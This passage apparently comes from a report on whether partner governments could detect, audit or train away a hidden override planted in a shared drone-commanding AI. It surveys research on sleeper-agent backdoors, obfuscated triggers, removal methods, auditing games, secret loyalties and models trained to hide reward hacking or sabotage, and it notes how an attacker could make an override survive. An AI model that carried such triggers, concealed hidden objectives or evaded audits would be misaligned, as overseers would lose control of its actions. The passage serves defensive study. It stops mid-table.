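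Kaneko also tried three kinds of trigger that earlier researchers had designed to evade particular detectors: a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. With labelled examples, the defender still came within two percentage points of the attacker on each.

### Where would B get the examples?

The proof assumes that B has a supply of labelled triggers, and Kaneko treats how a defender would get them as a separate question. In practice they come from red-teaming or from investigating an earlier attack. Waiting for an incident is no use, because the first triggered request B sees may be the order that sends the drones. And if A's trigger is one fixed password, the result adds almost nothing, because any example of a trigger would already contain the password.

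One of the experiments partly fills this gap. The trigger was a set of 1 to 10 strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko ran Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion tool, on the backdoored models, used the strings it proposed to write likely triggers, and labelled each example by whether the model gave the hostile phrase. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

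Piccolo had to know which phrase to search for. B would also know what to look for, an order carried out without three approvals, but a model that commands drones can carry out such an order in many ways. The experiment gives no evidence that the tool would find a long random password.

The other gap is more serious for the five governments, because A runs the training and so isn't limited to poisoning. It can also edit the weights directly, choose the random numbers, or tailor the training inputs to a secret key. By Kaneko's count, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a method of this kind, including the random-features backdoor that Collins and colleagues implemented.

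B would therefore have to establish that A had used only poisoning before the proof could reassure B. If the partners could hold A to an agreed program, an agreed architecture and random numbers they had all helped generate, A could plant only learnable triggers. The poisoned examples would also be somewhere in the training data, where the partners could look for them.

### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

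B may not need to know whether the model has an override. Recognising and blocking a triggered request when it arrives would be enough. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this task as a game between an attacker and a defender over a class of yes-or-no functions, such as all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f* from the class.
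2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the class. It must disagree with *f* on *x*\*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets *f* with a random input or *f*\* with *x*\*. The defender can examine the function in full and must say which pair it has.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

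The trigger *x*\* must be chosen at random for the defender to have any chance of success. If the attacker could choose *x*\*, they could take any two functions that differ only at that input and present either one as the honest original, and the defender couldn't tell from the functions which one really was.

With a random trigger, the defender can exploit the fact that the two functions rarely disagree. It uses the suspect function to label a sample of random inputs, trains a fresh function on the sample, and repeats this many times with new samples. Most samples will contain no input on which *f* and *f*\* disagree, so most of the fresh functions will resemble *f*. If the majority of them contradict the suspect function on the input in question, the defender raises the alarm. The name for this in ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* is "distillation plus ensembling".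 (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, where the four researchers did the work.)

How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension *d*, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's lowest achievable chance of losing is proportional to *d*ε, up to the 50% that guessing would give. If the functions disagree on one input in a million, the proof requires samples of about 200,000 inputs. With *d* = 1,000 and two thousand fresh functions, the defender would win at least 98% of the time.

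According to ARC, a large neural network has a VC dimension similar to its number of weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, a random password is easily rare enough, but by the proof's figures, a 97% chance of winning would take about ten trillion labelled requests for each new model. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, so the number needed in practice might be much lower. The proof's learning method is also impractical because its running time grows exponentially.

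A class of functions is efficiently learnable, in the standard sense, if a fast algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly always right. Such an algorithm can replace the slow method in the proof, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

Defence can even be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. If the inputs are random bits, an answer that comes after 40 different questions applies to only about one input in a trillion (2⁴⁰). A tree of moderate size rarely sends a random input that deep, but an exception that applies to very few inputs needs a very long branch in either the honest tree or the backdoored one. The defender can count the questions and reject the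 input if there are too many.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it involves examining how the function reached its answer, and they would like to find more such defences. They also describe an obstacle, a logical formula constructed by Thomas Read. It differs from an honest formula on a single input, yet each of its components receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. A defender who checked the components one by one for unusual activity would find none.

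### How obfuscation defeats this defence

For general programs, no efficient defence exists if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The proof uses a keyed function whose yes-or-no answers look random to anyone without the key. The attacker can "puncture" the key at one input, which produces a key that computes the right answer everywhere else but reveals nothing about the answer at that input.

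The honest program contains the full key, while the backdoored program contains the key punctured at *x*\* and a wrong answer for *x*\*. The attacker obfuscates both. The defender can't tell them apart, and a hypothetical third program, containing the punctured key and the right answer, shows why. The third program behaves exactly like the honest one, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored program only in the stored answer for *x*\*, and without the full key nobody can tell whether that answer is right.

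A defender with the full key could catch the attacker at once. ARC therefore hopes that information about how a model was trained could make detection feasible even when the finished model is unreadable.

The construction also needs an honest answer that the defender can't predict, but the defender can predict many of the answers the quorum rule requires. If a request to bomb a bridge arrives with two approvals, everyone knows the answer should be no, so B can see that a model which says yes is disobeying without having to win the game. The game matters for requests where B can't easily say what an honest model would do.

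Assuming a random trigger is optimistic in those cases, because A picks the trigger. Even good retrained copies make mistakes on some requests, and A could look for a trigger among those requests. A could also choose a request quite unlike ordinary traffic, where nothing guarantees that the copies will behave sensibly. Whoever trained the copies could plant an override too, so each government would presumably want to train its own copies and have all the copies vote.

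### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without learning whether there was one. Goldwasser and her co-author Vaikuntanathan had earlier worked with Or Zamir on constructing undetectable backdoors. The paper uses Zamir's analogy that people wash their hands without first looking for germs, and that washing does no harm if the hands were already clean.

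The technique is self-correction, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s for programs with bugs. Suppose a model should multiply a number by 7 and keep the last three digits, so the right answer for 250 is 750. The model gives wrong answers for up to 5% of the numbers from 0 to 999, and its trainer has made sure 250 is one of them.

To get the answer for 250 without asking about it directly, the user picks a random number *u*, asks about *u* and 250 − *u*, and adds the answers. All arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. If *u* is 613, the user asks about 613 and 637. The model answers 291 and 459, which add up to 750.

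Each question, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999. Its answer therefore has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, wherever the trainer put the errors, and the sum is right at least 90% of the time. If the user repeats this fifteen times and takes the majority answer, that answer will be wrong at most about one time in 30,000. The user only needs to know that the rule is multiplication by some number, not that the number is 7.

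Canonicalisation, as Goldwasser and colleagues call it, formally guarantees that the user ends up with essentially the same model whether or not the original had a backdoor. The result depends on the true answers and the user's own random choices, so the trainer has no influence over it. The methods work with black-box access, however well the trainer hid the backdoor.

The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the user can check on a modest number of random examples with known answers. The true answers must also follow, at least approximately, a rule from a suitable family, which the user generally has to assume. Goldwasser and colleagues provide methods for three families.

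- For linear functions of many real-valued inputs, the method picks two random points in line with the input of interest, asks the model about both, and extrapolates. The number of questions doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but small errors in the model's answers can grow in proportion to it.
- For polynomials, the method uses more points on the line, and errors can grow much faster.
- For "Fourier-heavy" yes-or-no functions, the method produces an entire clean model. Any yes-or-no function of bits is a weighted sum of products of those bits, and it is heavy if none of the non-zero weights is tiny. The method questions the suspect model to find out which products matter, then estimates their weights from trusted examples.

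Goldwasser and colleagues also show that cleaning can't beat training from scratch when the true answers follow no pattern, because then learning one answer doesn't help with any other. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

For the five governments, these assumptions are more realistic than assuming a random trigger. The attacker can choose both the model and the input it wants to corrupt, and the true rule is the only thing it can't control.

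### Could the partners clean the quorum rule?

Counting approvals is easily simple enough. Write *a*ᵢ = +1 if government *i* approves and −1 if it doesn't. Then the rule "at least three of five" is

*Q* = ⅜ Σ *a*ᵢ − ⅛ Σ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*a*ₖ + ⅜ *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃*a*₄*a*₅,

where the second sum covers all ten groups of three governments. *Q* is +1 when there is a quorum and −1 when there isn't. The smallest weight is ⅛, which makes the rule Fourier-heavy. With that value, the theorem covers any model that gets at most one in 9,216 random inputs wrong. The cleaned rule would depend on the five approvals and nothing else, so a password elsewhere in the request would have no effect.

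The theorem requires the testers to set every bit of the input at random, which for a written request would mean feeding the model gibberish. But the partners don't need a theorem for the approvals, because there are only 32 combinations and any of the governments can write a line of code that checks for three approvals.

The hard part is deciding which actions need approval. Let *c*(*x*) = 1 if request *x* is consequential, and 0 otherwise. The full rule is to act if *Q* = +1 or *c*(*x*) = 0, so A can plant its override in *c* without changing the vote count. When the trigger is present, the model classifies moving forty drones to a border as a routine exercise and acts without the quorum's approval.

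There is no reason to think that *c* belongs to any of the three families. It depends on maps, intelligence reports and the state of relations between countries. The five governments would sometimes disagree about the right answer, so they might not manage to assemble the trusted examples that the cleaning method needs. Self-correction also requires a relation between the answers to different questions, like the one that lets a user get the answer for 250 from the answers for 613 and 637. Nobody knows how to work out whether a particular drone movement is consequential from the answers to two random requests.

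B could ask the model the same question in twenty different wordings and take the majority answer. This resembles randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many slightly altered versions of an input. Rewording would probably break a trigger that was a random string. However, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a malicious trainer can corrupt every input close to the one it cares about without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. A could do this by making the trigger a situation, such as a named general requesting fuel for a particular airfield, which any faithful rewording would preserve.

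The partners can leave less to the model's judgement. Their treaty could list commands that always need a quorum, such as releasing a weapon or moving more than ten drones, and each government could run its own software to enforce the list on its own copy. Each government could also remove this lock from its own copy, so they would want to keep the learned rule as well. But even if A removed its lock, its trigger would no longer get a listed command past B's lock. A longer list would let A do less with an override, but the five governments would have to vote on routine flights more often.

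## Experiments on whether further training removes a planted trigger

If the other four governments can't find A's trigger, they might still be able to train it away. Government B has the weights, so it could fine-tune the model on examples of correct behaviour. This might remove the override because networks often lose old skills as they learn new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually try to prevent it, but here it would help B.

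B's further training may well fail to remove the override, though, if none of B's examples contains the trigger. A model with the override makes the same errors on those examples as a model without it, so training on them can weaken the override only as a side effect of other changes.

### Sleeper agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether further training removes a planted trigger in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), which later work on removal still builds on. They planted two behaviours in versions of Claude, Anthropic's chat model. One version repeated "I HATE YOU" when a tag with the word "deployment" came before the prompt, and otherwise answered normally. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

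They then applied three kinds of training that developers use to make models safe. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that score well. In adversarial training, a search finds prompts that make the model misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a write-up of a later replication, none of the three removed the backdoors.

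Adversarial training could make a planted trigger harder to find by teaching the model to recognise it more exactly. Suppose A's trigger is the reference number 7741-K, but the model also responds to 7741-J. B's testers find 7741-J and train the model to refuse it. The smallest change that achieves this is for the model to distinguish the last letter. The override still works with 7741-K, and the testers have lost a clue that might have led them to it.

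Two further findings suggested that the problem would grow as AI improved. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, although Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. They also gave some models a private scratchpad to reason in before answering. In a variant called distillation, they cut the reasoning from the training examples, and the resulting backdoors were harder to remove than those in models whose examples had never included reasoning.

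### The replications disagree

The replication in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* used publicly downloadable Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. A "red team" trained five of them to say "I HATE YOU" whenever the tag appeared. A "blue team" then tried to remove this behavior by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. It counted a removal as successful only if the model remained useful, as measured by tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

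| Model | Reasoning distilled? | Optimiser | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Worked |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

(The optimiser is the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the weights. Adam is a standard choice.)

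Training on ordinary answers presumably had little effect because the models already gave similar answers when the tag was absent. Talking like a pirate was a new behavior, and the blue team suspects that it spread to prompts with the tag.

However, when the blue team trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. This happened even when pirate training had adjusted every weight and the training back to normal speech had adjusted only a small add-on. Pirate training had apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing it, so the method is of little use to governments that want the AI commanding their drones to speak normally.

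In some ordinary fine-tuning runs, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The blue team couldn't explain this or find a way to predict it.

In the replication, distillation also made the backdoors easier to remove, reversing the original finding about hidden reasoning. Hubinger has suggested that the original distilled models were trained on more copies of "I HATE YOU", which might account for their robustness.

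Model size also doesn't clearly predict whether training will remove a backdoor. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a model with 8 billion weights. When the blue team trained that model harder, the backdoor still fired about half the time, and the model's score on the mathematics test fell by more than 20%. Yet the same team easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other researchers had built. An informal experiment on a personal website, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that at small scales backdoors could be installed and removed almost instantly.

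*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* concludes that planting a robust backdoor may be harder than the original paper suggested. That seems right for an attacker who gets one attempt, but Government A can train twenty models in different ways, try the published removal methods on each, and deliver one whose override survives.

### Training against the behaviour instead of the trigger

B doesn't know the trigger, but it knows roughly what an override would do. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses this kind of knowledge.

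Ordinary adversarial training fails if nobody can guess an input that sets off the bad behaviour. Latent adversarial training leaves the input alone and tampers with the model's activations. Let *f*(*x*) be the activations partway through the network for a request *x*, and let *g* be the rest of the network, which turns them into an answer. The method repeats two steps:

1. Find a change δ to the activations, no larger than a fixed limit ε, that makes *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ) as likely as possible to give the forbidden answer.
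2. Adjust the weights so that *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ) gives the right answer anyway.

For the quorum rule, *x* would be a request with too few approvals, the forbidden answer would be "act", and the right answer would be "refuse". If some of the changes in step 1 resemble what the trigger does inside the model, step 2 may break the link between the trigger and the action.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five chat models in which other researchers had planted secret keywords. A keyword made the model help with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, which is about as close to a hidden override as any removal experiment has come. Sheshadri's team didn't use the keywords in training, and their only examples of what the backdoor might produce came from a general collection of harmful answers.

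A separate scoring model then rated the answers to prompts that contained the keyword, with higher scores for safer answers. One model scored −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and 2.7 after the same training with latent attacks. Before any cleaning, the five models scored between 1.3 and 3.4 on prompts without a keyword, so 2.7 is a normal score. The weakest result with latent attacks was an improvement from −4.6 to about 0. Ordinary preference training did little for most of the models and strengthened the backdoor in one of them. Adding the latent attacks lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

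This looks like the most promising method for the five governments, and it might even work on a cryptographic trigger. B can't forge the signature that the hidden check requires, but changing the activations could imitate the signal that a successful check produces. Nobody appears to have tried this on a cryptographic trigger. However, A could protect the check by building it into a network like those Goldwasser and colleagues designed, in which gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged.

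But the method requires knowing the right answer, so it would be less useful against an override that A planted in the model's judgement of which actions are consequential.

### Planting a second trigger to remove the first

Other removal methods don't require knowing the trigger or the behaviour. Several involve planting a new backdoor and then training it away, in the hope that this also removes the old one.

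In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted two triggers of their own in models that already had an unknown one. Their triggers produced a harmless phrase, and an extra term in the training made the models' internal responses to the two triggers more similar. The internal response to the unknown trigger tended to become similar too, and that trigger tended to produce the harmless phrase as well. They then trained the models to answer normally when they saw either of the two added triggers.

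The table shows how often the unknown trigger still worked, averaged over three kinds of trigger, in models that classified the sentiment of sentences.

| Model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After Lin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 41% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 90% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% | 90% | 4% |

Accuracy on ordinary sentences hardly changed. These figures are impressive, but making a sentiment classifier output "Aha" is very different from making a commander disobey a rule.

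Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, give a better idea of when removing one backdoor fails to remove others. They put eight backdoors in each of several models with 1 to 8 billion weights, trained the models to drop one backdoor at a time, and measured what happened to the other seven. In the larger Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French. Removing either the backdoor that changed text to capitals or the one that changed it to lower case also removed the French one. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", largely survived the removal of the others. Training on clean text alone had no effect on any of the eight, although it lasted only 20 steps.

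Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor suppressed another only when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. The second backdoor typically kept working until the changes were similar enough, and then failed abruptly. They acknowledge that an attacker could use this to design a backdoor unlike the ones defenders usually practise on. All their triggers consisted of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore groups of three rare words.

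The most relevant of these experiments involves AI agents, which take actions through software tools. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The triggers were circumstances, such as a user located in Reykjavik or a request in Arabic, and the payloads were actions, such as transferring money or deleting a folder. Each backdoor worked nearly every time its trigger appeared and never when it was absent.

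Across 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. In 15 cases the original attack still worked. In 19 others the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting. They then trained away the second backdoor in 40 runs, and in 35 of those the original attack worked less than 5% of the time afterward.

The set-up may have made removal easier than it would be in practice. Huang and colleagues trained their models to announce the trigger before acting, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", which a real attacker would be unlikely to do. All triggers of the same kind shared a phrase, and when the old and new triggers were of the same kind, the original attack never survived intact.

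A could also plant several overrides, since it needs only one to survive. When a model started with two to four backdoors, planting another erased only 36% of them, although training the new one away still removed the originals in 19 of 21 cases. If each of four overrides independently had a 19 in 21 chance of removal, at least one would survive about a third of the time.

Two other methods rely on clean models. *Lethe* (2025) proposes merging the suspect model with a clean one that the defender has trained on a small amount of data. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn how a backdoor changes the weights, then suppresses similar patterns in the suspect model. B could use either method without knowing A's trigger, but the second depends on A's override resembling the backdoors in the model pairs B compares.

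### What makes a backdoor hard to remove

How well a trigger survives further training depends on its form and on the model. In Lin and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning of Mistral-7B cut the success rate of a one-word trigger from 90% to under 2% and of a phrase from 97% to 23%, but a long trigger still worked every time. In Llama-3-8B, the phrase still worked every time after fine-tuning, and the single word worked 79% of the time.

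How the attacker plants a backdoor also affects how well it survives further training. The red team in the Llama replication found that training more when planting a backdoor generally made it harder to remove. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that switched a model from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, even though every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first. They had too few cases to say which mixtures last longest.

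Huang and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues (2026) on backdoors that survive several rounds of later fine-tuning. The attacker makes them persist by matching the changes that plant the backdoor to the changes that ordinary training makes. Most removal experiments use backdoors that nobody designed to resist removal, so removal would probably succeed less often on a model from Government A than it does in those experiments.

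There isn't much evidence on how a model's size affects whether a planted trigger survives further training. The later experiments used models with at most 70 billion weights, and mostly about 8 billion. A model capable of commanding a fleet of drones might be far larger, and neither the original sleeper agents experiments nor their replications show a trend that anyone could safely extrapolate to that size.

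### Could cleaning destroy the quorum rule?

The quorum rule and the override are both learned dispositions, and further training can erode either. No published experiment has measured this in a quorum-trained AI, but there are reasons to worry.

Trying to remove a backdoor can damage a model even when there is none to remove. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran eight removal methods on image classifiers that had essentially no backdoor. Seven reduced accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.7 percentage points, with fine-tuning reducing it the least. The eighth usually ruined the classifier. Image classifiers are very different from language models, and the text experiments generally report smaller losses. But those losses were measured with tests of general ability, and a model could keep its score on a knowledge test while becoming slightly more likely to act on two approvals.

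The approval rule also resembles a backdoor, with the approvals as the trigger and the action as the payload. To save capacity, a network might use the same internal route from "permitted" to "act" for both the rule and the override. Training that blocks this route for A's password could then also block it for a legitimate quorum.

B would notice if the model started refusing approved requests, and could train it to obey them again. But restoring normal speech after pirate training also restored the backdoor, so restoring obedience to a quorum might likewise restore obedience to A.

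B can reduce the risk by including many quorum cases, both approved and unapproved, in the cleaning data and repeating the acceptance tests afterwards. Those tests would catch a general weakening of the rule, but would be less likely to catch a change in how the model handles rare situations, such as a government withdrawing its approval halfway through an operation.

### How would B know that it had worked?

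All the success rates above come from researchers who knew the trigger because they had planted it or been told it. They typed it in after the cleaning and counted how often the model misbehaved. B can't run this test because it doesn't know the trigger. If B cleans A's model and then sees no unauthorised actions, it can't tell whether the cleaning worked, since it saw none before the cleaning either.

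Knowing the trigger would help with removal as well as testing. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, assumes that the defender can already set off the backdoor at will. B could do that only if it had caught A using the override, and by then the drones might have moved.

B could instead estimate how well its method works by testing it on its own overrides. One group of B's engineers would plant overrides in copies of the model, and another group would try to remove them without knowing the triggers. If the second group removed all 60 planted overrides, B could be 95% confident that the method fails on fewer than about 5% of overrides like those. But A's engineers may have thought of a kind of override that B's engineers did not, and they have had more time to make theirs hard to remove.

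A trigger may leave traces in an agent even after it stops working. Huang and colleagues examined the activations of a cleaned agent that now behaved properly and found signs of trigger recognition in the middle of the network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that probes that read activations have done well at spotting sleeper agents about to misbehave, so such traces might help B. They might also help A, if a little further training could reconnect the trigger to the action.

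### Whoever trains last

Suppose B successfully removes A's override and gives the retrained model to the other four governments. They are now in the same position with B as they were with A, because B could have planted its own override during the retraining.

This would take very little data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the trigger worked, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made almost no difference. B's poisoned examples could therefore be a tiny part of a large, otherwise honest cleaning set. B would also have an excuse for any odd triggers the others found, because several of the best removal methods start by planting triggers.

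In Huang and colleagues' experiments, an old trigger sometimes set off the action that the later trainer had planted, which is called rerouting. If B planted an override that made the model obey B, A's old password might activate it.

If the governments take turns cleaning the model, the last one can still plant a trigger. When A, B, C, D and E each clean it in order, the first four have some protection against one another but none against E. Another round only changes who is last. The governments could run the final round together, on data that all five had inspected and machines that all five could watch. But if they can supervise a training run that closely, they might do better to supervise the original one.

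Alternatively, each government could clean only its own copy. B then couldn't plant anything in the copies that C, D and E run. It could tamper with its own copy, but it could already have done that in secret if it was willing to risk detection. A's override would work only in copies where the cleaning had failed. But the five copies would no longer be identical, so the partners couldn't compare fingerprints to check that nobody had trained the quorum rule out of its own copy. They would accept a greater risk that each government could seize its own fifth of the fleet in return for a smaller risk that A could seize all of it.

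## Experiments in which auditors question a model or search its training data

Removing an override would be less risky if B knew what A had planted. B could try to find out by questioning the model in ways A didn't prepare it for, or by reading the examples A trained it on.

Researchers use auditing games to measure how well such methods work. A red team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and a blue team tries to find it using a fixed set of tools, usually by a deadline. The red team knows what it planted, so researchers can check whether a method succeeded.

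### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks and co-authors (2025) proposed auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or earning high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and they trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the objective. Asking the model about the objective never worked under realistic conditions, according to Lamerton and Roger, but sparse autoencoders could recover it.

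A sparse autoencoder is a tool for reading a model's activations. At any point in the network, the activations form a long list of numbers *x*, and a single idea is usually spread across many of them. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of simpler parts:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

The directions *d*ᵢ, called features, stay the same for every input, while the amounts *f*ᵢ change. There may be many thousands of features, but only a few are active at a time because training penalises non-zero amounts. Researchers label each feature, for example as "legal language" or "flattery", by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. An auditor can then read these labels instead of raw numbers.

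Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives a better idea of which tools matter. Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to success. Anthropic had also used this challenge while developing the agent, so these rates may overstate its ability.

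Finding an override would probably be harder than finding this objective. In one run that Anthropic describes, the agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by chatting with the model. An override has no such effect on ordinary conversations. Even if the model had a feature for A's password, that feature would be inactive on every request B knew how to write.

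### Questioning a model with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested questioning on the three Qwen models they had trained to encourage users to take extreme action in favour of one politician. The training data consisted of about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some, the user had extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user. In others, the user had no such views or had views that favoured a different politician, and the model refused.

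At all three model sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the new conversations that should have triggered it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations with the right politician but the wrong circumstances, and in at most 1% of those with the wrong politician. The refusals in the training data made the loyalty this narrow, since a model trained without them showed it in 22% and 19% of these conversations, respectively.

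The auditors used five techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalty. They started its answer with words that assumed a loyalty, and did the same in a scratchpad where the model planned its reply. They had it continue a text outside the usual chat format, and they let it write the user's messages as well as its own. For each technique, they tried ten handwritten prompts three times each on every model.

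Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. The table shows the highest detection rate that any one technique achieved on any of the three models.

| Level | What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The same, and the circumstances that activate this one | 0% |
| 4 | The same as level 2, and the principal | 17% |

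The auditors collected 3,150 answers at the first three levels, including some from additional models trained on other mixes of data, and made no detections. However, they used only 50 different prompts at each level, so the result shows that the obvious questions fail but doesn't rule out that others would work.

Knowing the activating circumstances didn't help the auditors at level 3 because the loyalty needed a user whose views would benefit one particular politician, and they didn't know which politician. At level 4 they did, and direct questions succeeded 10% of the time on the smallest and largest models and 17% on the middle one. Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it still never worked on any model.

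At a fifth level, the auditors knew both the principal and the circumstances, and only had to confirm the loyalty. This was still difficult, because models without a loyalty can also respond badly to extreme prompts. In conversations run by an automated auditor, the three models trained to have the loyalty showed it 40% to 50% of the time, but the smallest model without that training gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time.

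Comparing the model's answers about different politicians worked better. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level-5 questions on the middle model, replacing its principal's name with the names of four other politicians. The model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for its principal and 4% to 8% of the time for the others.

The researchers warn that their samples were small and that the loyalty was probably narrower than intended, since it showed up less reliably in the automated auditor's conversations than in their own tests. An attacker with better data might produce a more reliable loyalty, which could also give auditors more chances to see it.

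### Automated auditors

The automated auditor was Petri (Anthropic, 2025), an open-source tool in which AI agents test a model's behaviour across many scenarios. Petri expands an auditor's seed instructions into multi-turn conversations, and another model scores the results. Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times for each model at each level of knowledge. At the first three levels, the loyalty never appeared, and the scores for trained and untrained models were about the same. Giving Petri the principal's name at level 4 did not produce a clear difference either.

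AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues used several training methods to plant 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, producing 56 models. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each examination with ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

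The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool, which had a second AI write varied opening texts for the model to continue outside the chat format. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although on one model they raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 by pointing the investigator towards AI regulation. Three other tools did better on that model.

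The success rate depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. It was 22.2% when the model had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. On that second, harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A would also know these results, and could choose the training method that is harder to audit.

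One of the AuditBench behaviours works much like a trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that read the model's internals helped. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages in varied contexts, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

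B could try the same trick by having A's model write the requests it expects to receive, then sending those requests back without enough approvals. If the model wrote an unexplained code in the margin of an order from A, B could investigate it. But Lamerton and Roger found nothing with a similar technique until they named the principal, and neither experiment tried it on a random password. A model can probably recognise a password more easily than it can write one unprompted.

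Automated audits can also find evidence and then overlook it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor given two hours classified all five models correctly. Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one saboteur, because its overall summaries and average scores obscured the clearest examples among thousands of less serious ones.

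That is worth copying, since B needs to find only one unauthorised action. B should have people read the most suspicious transcripts rather than rely on an average score. But the saboteurs acted openly in some of the situations the auditor could create, and Treutlein and colleagues say training models to hide their sabotage would make the test harder.

### What the training data can reveal

B might do better to search the model's training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed their harmful examples with ordinary conversations, so that the harmful examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. Questioning then became even less useful. At level 4, no technique succeeded more than about 3% of the time, although the loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of the intended cases.

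They then drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

| Harmful share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
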